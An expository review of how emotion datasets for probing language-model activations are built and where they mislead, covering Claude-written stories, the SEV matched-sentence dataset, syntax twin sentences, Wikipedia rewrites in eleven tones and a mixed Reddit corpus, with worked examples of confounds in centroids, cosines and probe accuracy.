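To check whether story plots had leaked into the vectors, the researchers steered Claude with 12 of them while asking "What just happened?". Claude replied each time that it lacked context, and it never invented events such as an eviction or a lost job. The vectors therefore probably carry little specific story content, though stylistic habits from the stories would be harder to notice in such short answers.

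### A model probed on its own text

Having Claude write the stories fits the main purpose of the study. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know what Claude associates with the word "nervous", and its own stories are a direct record of that. The researchers also suggest that biases in the generated dialogues may be informative, because they could reflect Claude's expectations about how people respond emotionally.

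The same choice also makes the method circular. Suppose Claude has wrongly learned that nervous people nearly always have sweaty palms. It will write stories about sweaty palms, represent them as nervousness when it reads the stories, and produce a clean "nervous" vector. That vector may not respond to text about a nervous person who becomes quiet or tells too many jokes. Hollowell quotes the original study's warning that its probes "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

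A model might process its own writing differently from other text. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this by having two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write 1,539 stories and then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

| Model reading | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
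| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Both models, including Apertus, did better on Gemma's stories than on Apertus's, and the difference was large for arousal. Performance therefore depended on which model wrote the stories, not on whether a model was reading its own text. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but they did not analyse the text.

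Hollowell uses another way to avoid testing a model on its own writing: Gemma 2 27B reads stories written by Claude. He argues against letting each model write its own stories when comparing models, since a difference could then come from the writing or the reading. His valence correlation of 0.72 is close to the original 0.81, and with only 45 emotions the gap could easily be due to chance. The overall arrangement of the vectors therefore doesn't depend on Claude reading its own text. It may still depend on how Claude portrays emotions in fiction, because the same model wrote every story in both studies.

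Only some of the original checks address that problem. The search through natural documents addresses it most directly, since people wrote many of those documents. The messages with implied emotions and the drug doses also help, because they look nothing like the stories. The human ratings are less useful because they concern emotion words, not how people express emotions. The generated dialogues don't help if Claude has the same blind spots in dialogue as in fiction.

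Even the search through natural documents can reveal only false alarms, not the passages a vector misses. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 angry passages, of which 6,000 are openly angry and 4,000 are sarcastic or coldly polite. A vector that detects only open anger and a vector that detects all anger would both produce a list of top passages that are all angry. The first vector gives the 4,000 other passages low scores, so they never appear on its list. To count them, people would have to label a sample of passages for anger without seeing the scores.

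Another experiment suggests that such misses occur. The researchers generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but displays another, such as an employee who is desperate for a promotion but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got it will do well. They generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairs of 15 emotions. The vectors for the hidden emotions pointed in very different directions from the story vectors for the same emotions. In natural text, the hidden-anger vector responded to people saying "I am not angry" when they had reason to be.

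Sofroniew and colleagues interpret these vectors as representing the act of deflecting an emotion, not a hidden emotional state. When users criticised Claude and it answered calmly, the hidden-anger vector was active during the reply but the story-based anger vector was not. Looking for anger with only the story-based anger vector could therefore miss text in which a speaker has reason to be angry but denies it.

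Building the vectors from human text would test the dependence on Claude more directly. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found valence and arousal axes in three open models using the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, but with a different method and far fewer emotions. Hollowell proposes repeating the original procedure with only Claude's stories replaced, either by another model's or by human-written ones. If the human stories produced nearly the same 171 vectors, the choice of generator would matter much less.

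## Matched sentence sets for emotion and for syntax

Claude's stories shared their premises across emotions, but the events differed, so the emotion vectors could partly represent plots. Two other designs are much more tightly controlled. The SEV dataset (Scenario-Event with Valence) uses exactly the same text for every emotion. A set of sentence pairs for studying grammar keeps the structure the same and changes the content. The probed models did not write the sentences in either case.

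### The same text under six emotions

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional replies. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 20 neutral first-person scenarios in each of eight everyday domains, such as work, housing and travel. It then wrote a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome for each scenario, for 480 items in total. In one example, someone submits a weekly report, and the manager either praises it, notes the milestones or wants it redone. The three outcomes had to be similar in structure and length, and the prompt banned explicit emotion words.

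The emotion labels come from a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, such as "Always reply in anger", rather than from the outcomes. Wang and colleagues ran each item through Llama 3.2 3B six times, once each for anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, and recorded the activation at the last input token, just before the reply. In one run, the prompt called for an angry reply to news of a successful brainstorming session.

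SEV therefore concerns the emotion a model is about to express, and it can't show whether the model recognises anger in a text. This focus also makes the exact match possible, because the same sentence can come before an angry or a joyful reply, whereas an angry sentence and a joyful one have to differ in wording.

### Subtracting the mean within each group

The six runs on one item form a group. If $h_{g,e}$ is the activation for item $g$ and emotion $e$, subtracting the group's mean gives

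$$\delta_{g,e} = h_{g,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} h_{g,e'}$$

Averaging $\delta_{g,e}$ over all items and scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction for emotion $e$.

In an example with two items, two emotions and two dimensions, the brainstorming item adds $(10, 2)$ to the activation and an item about a flight adds $(2, 8)$. Anger adds $(3, 0)$ and happiness adds $(1, 2)$.

| Item | Angry | Happy | Group mean | Angry minus mean | Happy minus mean |
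|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | (13, 2) | (11, 4) | (12, 3) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Flight | (5, 8) | (3, 10) | (4, 9) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The content of the items has canceled out, and both items give the same anger direction. Without matching, a researcher might compare the angry brainstorming run with the happy flight run. The difference would be $(10, -8)$, of which only $(2, -2)$ comes from emotion.

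When every group is complete, subtracting each group's mean gives the same averaged direction as subtracting one overall mean, as in the study of Claude's stories. The direction improves because every class uses identical text. Subtracting group by group mainly changes the individual points, which makes it much easier for a probe to separate the classes. In the example, the raw activations for the angry runs score 11 and −3 along $(1, -1)$, and those for the happy runs score 7 and −7. The happy brainstorming run scores higher than the angry flight run, so AUROC is 0.75. After the subtraction, both angry runs score 2, both happy runs score −2, and AUROC is 1.

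A probe for natural messages can't use this subtraction, because a real user's message doesn't come with five versions expressing other emotions.

### The perfect score at layer 0

After the subtraction, a linear probe identified the six emotions with an F1 score of 1.0 at layer 0, the model's first layer. Wang and colleagues present this as distinct emotion clusters emerging very early. But the system prompt names the emotion, so the probe could just be detecting the name.

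The last input token is the same in all six runs, so its starting vector is the same too. The first attention module then brings in information from earlier tokens, which at that point still have only their own starting vectors. The six inputs differ only in the name of the emotion, so any difference at the last token after this step has to come from that name. The first layer's MLP can only transform what the attention module brought in. The score of 1.0 therefore shows that the first layer passes on which word the prompt contained, but it isn't evidence that the model has computed anything about emotion.

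The ban on emotion words doesn't help, because it applies to the items, and the word that varies with the label is in the system prompt. If an item had contained the word "happy", all six runs would have included it, and the subtraction would have removed most of its effect, but the subtraction keeps the effect of the word in the system prompt. Suppose the word "anger" adds $(0, 4)$ to both angry runs in the example, and "happiness" adds nothing. The anger direction then becomes $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, -1)$. It is still identical for both items, so finding the same direction in every context doesn't rule out that it partly represents the word.

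According to the lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, which its authors wrote for the ICML 2026 conference, the input texts contain no emotion words, so differences between activations can only come from the emotion mechanism. The scenarios contain no emotion words, but the full input does.

The later layers are harder to interpret. In the raw activations, clusters start to form at layer 9, and by layer 12 anger is close to disgust and sadness is close to fear. This looks like knowledge about emotions, but it could also be knowledge about the six names, since words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors.

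Results for the early layers differ when the texts contain no emotion words. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) says that the prompts of Wang and colleagues name the emotion under study, and offers 192 short stories that convey an emotion only through the situation. Each story has a neutral version with the same characters and setting. In one story, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he finds that the fund has grown by 4%.

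In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) had already tested six models on a smaller set of 96 such stories and their twins. Probes separated emotional from neutral stories with an AUROC of 1.000, but only at layer 3 or later. Telling eight emotions apart was somewhat harder. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.99, compared with almost exactly 1 on human-written texts containing emotion words. So models represent specific emotions even when the text doesn't name them. However, a story and its twin still differ in some words that hint at the emotion, such as "died", and Keeman wrote all the stories without having other people confirm which emotion each conveys.

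### Steering with directions and with circuits

Wang and colleagues have better evidence than the probe. They removed the emotion instruction, added an emotion direction to the last input token's activation in layers 11 to 20, and generated replies with Llama. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply's style matched the target emotion, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. The style matched in 91.22% of cases.

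They then looked for the circuit behind each direction, meaning the neurons and attention heads that produce it. They ranked neurons by how strongly each one's output pushes the activation along the emotion direction. They tested attention heads by switching off one at a time and measuring how far the activation's score along the direction fell. Each emotion's circuit has about 560 components, an average of ten per attention or MLP module. When they added to each component the average difference it had shown under the emotion instruction, 99.65% of replies matched the emotion.

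The table compares both methods with the plain instruction. It includes a repeat on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, where the circuit changes were twice as strong.

| Matching replies (%) | Llama, instruction | Llama, directions | Llama, circuits | Qwen, instruction | Qwen, directions | Qwen, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
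| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 99.0 | 91.2 | 99.7 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

In Llama, the directions do more than record a word, because adding them makes the replies emotional even when the word is absent. But a vector representing an instruction to reply in anger would have the same effect. The circuit method has the same ambiguity, since it restores part of the activity that the instruction caused. To distinguish a representation of anger from one of the instruction, an experiment could elicit anger without naming it, for instance by asking for the reply of someone whose bicycle has just been stolen, and compare the resulting direction with the original.

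The Qwen results are much weaker. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions, but it expressed anger in 96% of runs when told to, so the method may just work better on Llama. How well the circuits worked also depended on the outcome in the text. They produced sad replies in 32% of cases after positive outcomes and 96% after negative ones, while happy replies fell from 100% to 60%. A direction that works this unevenly is not independent of context, which can be seen here only because the dataset pairs every emotion with all three outcomes.

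The evidence for Qwen's attention heads is also mixed. Strengthening the selected heads had a much larger effect than strengthening random ones. But switching off one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129 points, more than switching off the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions.

### A test set from the same prompts

All the success rates above come from a second set of 480 items, which Wang and colleagues generated by the same procedure as the first. They call this second set out-of-domain and say it verifies that the mechanisms are "transferable to any natural language input".

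If its items are really new, the second set rules out the possibility that the direction worked only because of peculiarities in the original 480 items, since such a direction would fail on new ones. But if GPT-4o-mini is asked twice for 20 neutral scenarios about work, it may well describe a team meeting both times, and the paper doesn't report how many items are near-duplicates.

Results on these sets may not transfer to human text. Every item in both sets is a tidy first-person sentence followed by a one-sentence outcome. Real users write fragments, long complaints and questions, and many never say how things turned out. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets to the same specification, so any pattern in its writing that the method relies on will appear in both. The emotion classifier trained on Claude's dialogues had this problem, doing well on held-out dialogues but poorly on natural documents.

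This kind of test set is common. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) describes 1,280 model-written scenarios for eight emotions, half used to extract vectors and half to evaluate them. SEV's eight domains would allow a harder test without new data: computing the directions on seven domains and testing them on the eighth. Items from another generator would make the test harder still. Only messages written by people would test the claim about natural language.

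### Sentence pairs that share only their grammar

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) average over a group of otherwise unrelated sentences to keep the grammatical structure they share, whereas in SEV the group mean contains what the researchers want to remove.

They define structure as a sequence of parts of speech, which they call a template. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same template. They built the dataset in three steps:

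1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed templates for statements of 6 to 10 words and wrote up to 100 sentences for each, tagging every word with its part of speech.
2. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, dropped templates that kept producing unnatural ones, and kept those with at least five sentences. This left 2,098 sentences in 96 templates, or about 22 per template.
3. Gemini or ChatGPT wrote a twin for every sentence, with the same template but an unrelated meaning. The average word overlap within a pair was only 0.1.

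ChatGPT also paraphrased each sentence with a different structure, and language models translated the sentences into six languages. The researchers used the paraphrases and translations to study meaning.

The main model probed was DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. For a sentence with activation $X$, the syntax centroid $S$ is the mean activation of the twins that have the same template. If the twins' meanings are unrelated, their contributions to the mean largely cancel. With 22 sentences, the leftover meaning shrinks to about a fifth of its size in a single sentence ($1/\sqrt{22} \approx 0.21$), but with five sentences it is still almost half. The researchers project the centroid out of the activation, just as Sofroniew and colleagues projected neutral components out of their emotion vectors. The researchers treat meaning the same way, using the mean activation of a sentence's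 six translations as the meaning centroid.

To test the effect, they trained a linear probe on the twins to identify which of the 96 templates a sentence has, then applied it to the original sentences. For meaning, they measured how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three most similar of all the paraphrases. These are the best results at any layer of DeepSeek-V3:

| Component removed | Template identified | Paraphrase in top three |
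|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's own syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's own meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A random meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing the correct syntax centroid reduces the probe's accuracy to almost zero, while removing a random one barely changes it. The pattern was the same in Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, where removing the correct centroid lowered accuracy from 0.82 and 0.86, respectively, to 0.01, about the level of guessing.

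The size of the drop is not very surprising, because the centroids are averages of the same twins used to train the probe, so the removal targets almost exactly what the probe detects. A new probe trained on the altered activations might still detect the template from other information in them. The comparison with random centroids is more informative because it shows that each centroid is specific to its template.

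Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether sentences that are close together in the model's activations have twins that are close together too. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), the score was above 0.7 at every layer when they joined the activations of the last six tokens end to end. It was lower, though above 0.4, when they averaged the tokens' activations, which discards word order.

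The two measures support different conclusions about whether syntax and meaning are separable. Removing the syntax centroid made the neighbourhoods of sentences and their paraphrases less alike, especially in the middle layers, but it made individual paraphrases slightly easier to find. The second result may arise because the prompt asked for paraphrases with a different structure, so removing the original sentence's structure could bring it closer to its paraphrase.

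### What the pairs hold constant besides grammar

Sentences with the same template also have the same number of words, and they often share function words because English has few articles and auxiliary verbs. In one printed group, the sentences begin "We can", "You could", "We should" and "She will". The syntax centroid therefore includes whatever the model represents about length and function words. Random centroids don't control for this, because they usually come from templates that differ in both. A classifier given only sentence length and function words would show how much of the 0.85 these features can explain.

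The researchers considered whether a template fixes the sentence structure. In their example "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words describe the eating. Another sentence with the same parts of speech could end in a phrase that describes the noun before it, as in "the twist in the plot". They inspected examples from every template and found that each template nearly always produced a single structure. They also had a native or advanced speaker check at least 50 translations per language, and repeated the process until the whole sample was acceptable. They don't report running a separate tagging program on the English sentences, although one could quickly find twins that don't match.

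Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that sentences of at most ten words may not represent longer ones. They also include no human-written sentences. Testing on human-written sentences would be much easier for syntax than for emotion, because a tagging program can find sentences with the same template in any large human corpus, and the labels would not depend on anyone's judgement of what the writer felt.

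## Emotion datasets that start from human sentences

Researchers can use human writing in an emotion dataset while keeping some control over the labels. They can have a model rewrite existing text in several emotions, so that the model adds the emotion to content people wrote. Or they can keep human text that already expresses an emotion and generate only what is missing. Both approaches produced large datasets in 2025.

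### Rewriting Wikipedia in eleven tones

Many chatbots look up passages on the web before they answer, and a sarcastic passage can mislead them. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) built the dataset in *Reading with Intent* to study this problem, so they needed the same facts in different tones.

The researchers retrieved the ten closest Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, which gave 370,920 different passages. Language models then rewrote the passages in 11 tones: anger, condescension, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happiness, humour, sadness, sarcasm and surprise. For each passage and tone, the researchers picked one of five models at random (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Phi-3, Gemma or Mistral 7B).

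Because the same passages recur across tones, topic should predict very little about emotion, and choosing the model at random stops any one generator's style from predicting it. The dataset has 3,636,592 different rewrites, or 89% of the 4.08 million that one rewrite per passage and tone would give. If some tones lost more passages than others, topic would predict emotion slightly.

In Anthropic's stories, the events changed with the emotion, but here the facts stay fixed, so only the wording can express the emotion. An encyclopedia entry on the depth of a lake contains nothing to be angry about, so a model can make it sound angry only by adding angry language. A probe trained on such text could learn to recognize angry wording without learning anything about the situations that make people angry.

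The rewrites were only about 20 words longer than the originals on average, but the phrasing changed a lot. Reichman and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical, and found values of 0.3 for single words, 4 for pairs of words and 11 for runs of three. The pooled output of all five models was closer to the originals than any single model's output. Part of that gain is guaranteed, because the divergence of a mixture can't exceed the average divergence of its parts.

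The researchers read samples of the output and revised the prompts until the rewrites seemed fluent and fitted the tone, but they don't report how many rewrites have the right label. Their human evaluation tested the dataset indirectly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on some of the rewrites to translate text from one emotion to another, then had it translate 1,350 Reddit comments into a different emotion and back. Crowd workers generally judged that the model's versions conveyed the emotion better than the original comments did.

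Reichman and colleagues take this as evidence that the dataset captures how people write emotionally, but it could equally be a sign of exaggeration. One comment expressing fear began "They're honestly a cult at this point", and its round trip ended with "They're coming for us all." The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't control how intense an emotion is.

### From rewrites to an emotion subspace

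In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), Reichman, Avsian and Heck used the rewrites to look for a small set of directions in which language models represent emotion. They probed the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, along with Ministral 8B.

They averaged the activations of all tokens in each text, subtracted the dataset mean, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which on centred data finds the same directions as principal component analysis. The top 50 directions, out of Llama's 4,096, form what they call the emotional subspace.

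SVD doesn't use the labels, so its leading directions can reflect topic as well as emotion. The researchers expected these directions to be emotional because emotion is the main thing that varies systematically in the dataset. But the passages also differ in topic, and crossing topic with emotion only stops one from predicting the other. It doesn't remove topic from the total variation. If topic moves the activations by 10 units along one direction and emotion moves them by 2 along another, SVD will put topic first. Subtracting the average over all versions of the same passage, as Wang and colleagues did with SEV, would have removed most of the topic variation beforehand.

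The subspace seems to contain information about emotion. In base Llama, happiness, surprise and excitement lie at one end of the subspace's first direction, and anger and fear lie at the other. The order of the emotions also stays much the same from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. But these positions are averages over many texts, so they don't show how much of the variation between individual texts comes from emotion.

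A test on single neurons suggests that some emotion labels are very easy to detect. In base Llama, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer separated one of six basic emotions from all the others with an AUROC above 0.9. The share was already 76% in the first layer, which can do little more than combine information about which words are present. The six categories match those of the rewrites, and if the test used the rewrites, their vocabulary must make the emotion obvious. Length may also have contributed, because the researchers scored each neuron by its highest activation on any token, and a longer text offers more chances of a high value.

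### Eight human datasets

The real test is human text. Reichman and colleagues used eight datasets with emotion labels:

- Reddit comments (GoEmotions)
- English tweets (CARER)
- English news headlines (SemEval)
- English and Spanish tweets about particular events (EmoEvent)
- German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries
- Hindi short stories
- Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook
- French articles written for children

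The Reddit comments and headlines differ greatly from the rewrites in style. Sentences average 26 words in the rewrites, 9 in the comments and 6 in the headlines.

The researchers compared each emotion's centroid (its average activation) in the rewrites with its centroid in each human dataset. They also measured how well the distances between points matched. Stress-1 is the mismatch relative to the size of the distances, so 0 is a perfect match. Where other measures of distortion became extreme, the researchers reported the share of affected layers instead of a value, and the table counts those cases as severe. The table treats the English and Spanish halves of EmoEvent as separate test sets, for a total of nine.

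| Model | Cosine of matching centroids | Stress-1 | Test sets with severe distortion | Probe accuracy, all dimensions | Probe accuracy, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.84 | 0.38 | 1 of 9 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.93 | 0.46 | 4 of 9 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 of 9 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 0.90 | 0.56 | 9 of 9 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
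| Ministral 8B | 0.92 | 0.45 | 4 of 9 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The cosines suggest that the models represent emotion in nearly the same way in rewritten and human text. The probe results are much weaker, although the abstract of *Emotions Where Art Thou* calls the probes' performance "strong". The measures also rank the models differently. The instruction-tuned OLMo has severe distortion on every test set but the highest probe accuracy. Base Llama has the lowest stress, the lowest cosine and one of the two lowest accuracies.

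### Why a cosine of 0.9 may mean little

Take two centroids, $(10, 1)$ for anger in the rewrites and $(10, -1)$ for anger in human text. Their cosine is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose that every text has a first component of about 10, whatever its emotion, and that only the second component distinguishes the emotions. If the two datasets give anger vectors of $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, the vectors have a cosine of 0.98 even though they represent anger in opposite ways. Subtracting the shared part, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of −1.

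Activations from one model usually share a large component, so centring can change the result completely. Reichman and colleagues centred the rewrites before the SVD but don't state whether they centred the centroids before comparing them. Comparing mismatched emotions would help. If angry rewrites also have a cosine of 0.9 with joyful tweets, the table's figures are not evidence of a shared representation of anger.

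The researchers ran one control, using school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and the instruction-tuned Llama. The average distortion was 29, compared with an ideal value of 1, which supports their claim that the good scores depend on emotional content. The stress scores separate the two kinds of text less clearly, since the maths problems had a Stress-1 of 0.52 and the emotional news headlines did worse, at 0.60. The control doesn't include a cosine, which would have been the most useful number.

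Reichman and colleagues acknowledge the tension between their measures. They explain that centroids capture overall alignment, while stress and distortion measure finer differences in the distances between emotions, so strong alignment can coexist with local irregularities. The distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the overall alignment exists, and uncentred cosines would be weak evidence for that.

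### What the probe accuracies mean

The paper doesn't state how many classes the probes had to distinguish. Its steering results cover nine: sadness, happiness, fear, anger, neutral, disgust, envy, excitement and surprise. If the probes used nine equally common classes, random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.11, and the reported 0.42 to 0.46 would be about four times chance. If the classes are uneven, as in DailyDialog, the probes' advantage is smaller because always guessing the most common class gives a higher accuracy.

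On both the English and Spanish halves of EmoEvent, accuracy is 0.11 for four of the five models, which is chance level for nine classes. For base Llama, it is 0.55 on English and 0.50 on Spanish. A technical failure, such as mismatched labels, seems more likely than four models being unable to represent emotion in these tweets. Without EmoEvent, the averages for those four models rise to between 0.51 and 0.56.

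It is also unclear whether Reichman and colleagues trained the probes on rewrites or on human text. They describe the probes as trained on activations projected into the synthetic subspace and able to predict the emotions of human text. If they trained the probes on rewrites and tested them on human text, that would be a real test of transfer. If they trained them on projected human text, the result would show only that the 50 directions retain some information about emotion, and a fair baseline would be 50 directions chosen without any emotional text.

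Accuracy could be modest even with perfectly aligned and centred centroids, because individual texts vary so much. Suppose angry texts have an average score of 1 along some direction and joyful texts an average of −1, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. A cut-off at 0 would sort only 69% of the texts correctly. But the average of 400 texts from either group would have a standard error of 0.1, so the two centroids would look clearly separated.

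Reichman and colleagues also trained a small module to shift the activations within the subspace. This raised the share of human texts for which Llama named the target emotion from 8% to 84%. The result shows that changes within the subspace can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represents emotion, because the researchers trained the module to produce the target word. The effect also varied erratically with the number of dimensions. With anger as the target on English tweets, the module succeeded for 100% of texts with two dimensions, 2% with five, almost 100% with ten and 18% with fifteen.

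### Generated directions compared with human ones

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) test transfer more cleanly in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*. They used several human datasets and an existing set of model-written texts, each designed to evoke one emotion strongly. For each emotion, they extracted a direction from the differences between texts expressing it and texts expressing another. They then checked how often a new text with the emotion scored higher than one without it, so chance is 0.5.

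They did this twice for every human dataset, once with a direction from that dataset and once with the direction from the generated texts. The table shows their results averaged over the emotions.

| Human test data | Llama 3.1 8B, own direction | Llama, generated direction | Gemma 2 9B, own direction | Gemma, generated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' reports of events | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
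| Everyday dialogues | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Tweets | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The directions from generated text did about as well as those from the human datasets, or better, even though a direction taken from the test corpus could also benefit from that corpus's quirks. The generated-text directions scored 0.99 or higher on average on held-out generated text, but 0.79 on tweets. The direction taken from the tweets did no better, so the drop reflects harder text or labels rather than a failure of transfer.

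The same study helps with the centring problem. Taking differences between texts removes whatever all the texts share, and the directions from generated and human text were still similar in the later layers, especially for happiness and anger. In Gemma's early layers, some directions from generated text pointed opposite to those from human text.

There are two reasons for caution. Maheswaran and Desarkar report the best layer for each emotion and dataset, which inflates the scores for both kinds of direction. They also prompted the model to infer the emotion, whereas Reichman and colleagues fed in only the text. When Maheswaran and Desarkar trained ordinary probes to sort the tweets into emotions, Llama's best layer reached 0.81 with an instruction to identify the emotion but only 0.57 without one.

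That 0.57 is close to the 0.58 that Reichman and colleagues report on English tweets from the same source with the same version of Llama. The two studies may have used different sets of classes, so the match could be partly luck. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between high cosines and modest accuracies in the earlier results arises because emotion in tweets is hard for the model to read when it isn't asked to, and less because the text was rewritten.

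Pairwise and nine-way accuracy also can't be compared directly. In a nine-way task, the right label has to score higher than eight others. If it outscored each one 90% of the time, and these comparisons were independent, it would outscore all eight only 43% of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). Real comparisons between labels are not independent, but a pairwise score of 0.9 and a nine-way accuracy of 0.43 can still be consistent.

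### A Reddit corpus from three sources

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, kept real emotional text and supplemented it with model-generated text. They had Qwen3-32B sort 300,000 Reddit comments into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Many were neutral, so they had the same model rewrite neutral comments to express an assigned emotion. It also wrote about 60,000 new posts, using real comments with the target emotion as examples.

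The prompts made the output easy for a program to read. For classification, Qwen returned a JSON object with fields for whether the text was English, whether it had an emotion, and which of the seven labels applied. For rewriting and generation, Qwen had to put its text between an opening and a closing tag, so a program could discard any remark outside them. Each prompt asked for one text, so a missing reply couldn't shift the labels of other texts, as it can in a numbered list.

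Even with a strict format, a program can't always parse a model's replies. Zhang and Zhong gave the classification prompt to seven smaller models, and the share of unparseable replies ranged from 0.1% to 6.4%.

After generating the new text, they had Qwen classify it as well, which can catch text that doesn't fit the request. In the final corpus, Qwen judged 22% of the rewrites to be neutral, although each had a target emotion, compared with only 0.2% of the newly written posts. A rewrite has to preserve the facts of a dull comment, while a new post can be about anything that suits the emotion, so the new posts are more likely to be textbook examples.

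No human checked the labels, and Qwen judged its own writing. One printed example is labeled sadness, but its text is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" A single example can't give an error rate, but it shows that a probe's accuracy on this corpus measures agreement with Qwen3-32B's labels, which may differ from what the writer felt. Zhang and Zhong also probed smaller Qwen models, and they acknowledge the circularity.

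Zhang and Zhong trained probes on the final layer and tested them on equal numbers of texts from each class, so chance was 0.14. The best probe accuracy was 0.81 for Qwen3 8B and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Qwen3 8B for the emotion gave 0.79. In the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the probe reached 0.72 and the model's own answers 0.51. They conclude that the activations contain more emotional information than the answers show. That is probably true, but the probe had the advantage of learning from the training data how Qwen3-32B labels texts. If a small model called the "beautiful" comment joyful, its answer would count as wrong.

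They also report that accuracy is at chance before the first layer and peaks in the middle or later layers. The accuracy before the first layer is a poor measure of how much the words alone reveal, because their probes use only the last token, which at that stage has no information from the rest of the text. Averaging the starting vectors of all the tokens, as Hollowell did, would give a better measure.

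### Authorship as a cue

The final corpus has about 433,000 texts, and language models wrote 41% of them. The share differs greatly between classes.

| Class | Original comments | Rewritten | Newly generated | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 6,794 | 14,791 | 8,405 | 77% |
| Surprise | 7,773 | 14,032 | 8,763 | 75% |
| Disgust | 11,961 | 12,537 | 7,351 | 62% |
| Sadness | 23,094 | 15,514 | 10,506 | 53% |
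| Anger | 40,543 | 17,387 | 12,042 | 42% |
| Joy | 45,555 | 18,895 | 9,710 | 39% |
| Neutral | 121,232 | 26,371 | 136 | 18% |

Classes that were rarer among the original comments have a larger share of machine-written text, so authorship is a confound. A probe that can detect polished machine writing could use it to predict fear or surprise, and could use casual wording and bad punctuation to predict neutral. It could also use length, since the rewrites tend to be longer than the original comments.

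Zhang and Zhong balanced the classes by duplicating texts from the smaller classes for training and randomly dropping texts from the larger ones for testing. This equalises the number of texts per class but leaves the share of machine-written text unchanged. Suppose a classifier knows only who wrote each text, and answers "fear" for a machine and "neutral" for a person. On the balanced test set it would be right for 77% of the fear texts, 82% of the neutral ones and none of the others, which gives

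$$\frac{0.77 + 0.82}{7} \approx 0.23$$

That is well above the chance level of 0.14 but far below 0.81, so authorship alone can't explain the result. Authorship could explain much more for some pairs of classes. The same classifier would be right 80% of the time if it only had to tell fear from neutral.

A difference of means would absorb the same bias. Using the additive picture from the example about politics and sport, the direction from joy to fear would be

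$$d = (e_{\text{fear}} - e_{\text{joy}}) + 0.39\,(a_{\text{machine}} - a_{\text{human}})$$

where 0.39 is the gap between the machine-written shares of the two classes and $a$ is the vector for each kind of author.

How much the probes relied on this is unknown. A machine's style is harder to detect in these short texts than in the 500-word passages that Reinhart and colleagues tested. Zhang and Zhong's map of the probe outputs is also evidence against a dominant role for authorship. On the map, surprise lies near joy, and fear lies near sadness. If authorship alone had determined these positions, surprise would lie near fear, because the two classes have almost the same share of machine-written text.

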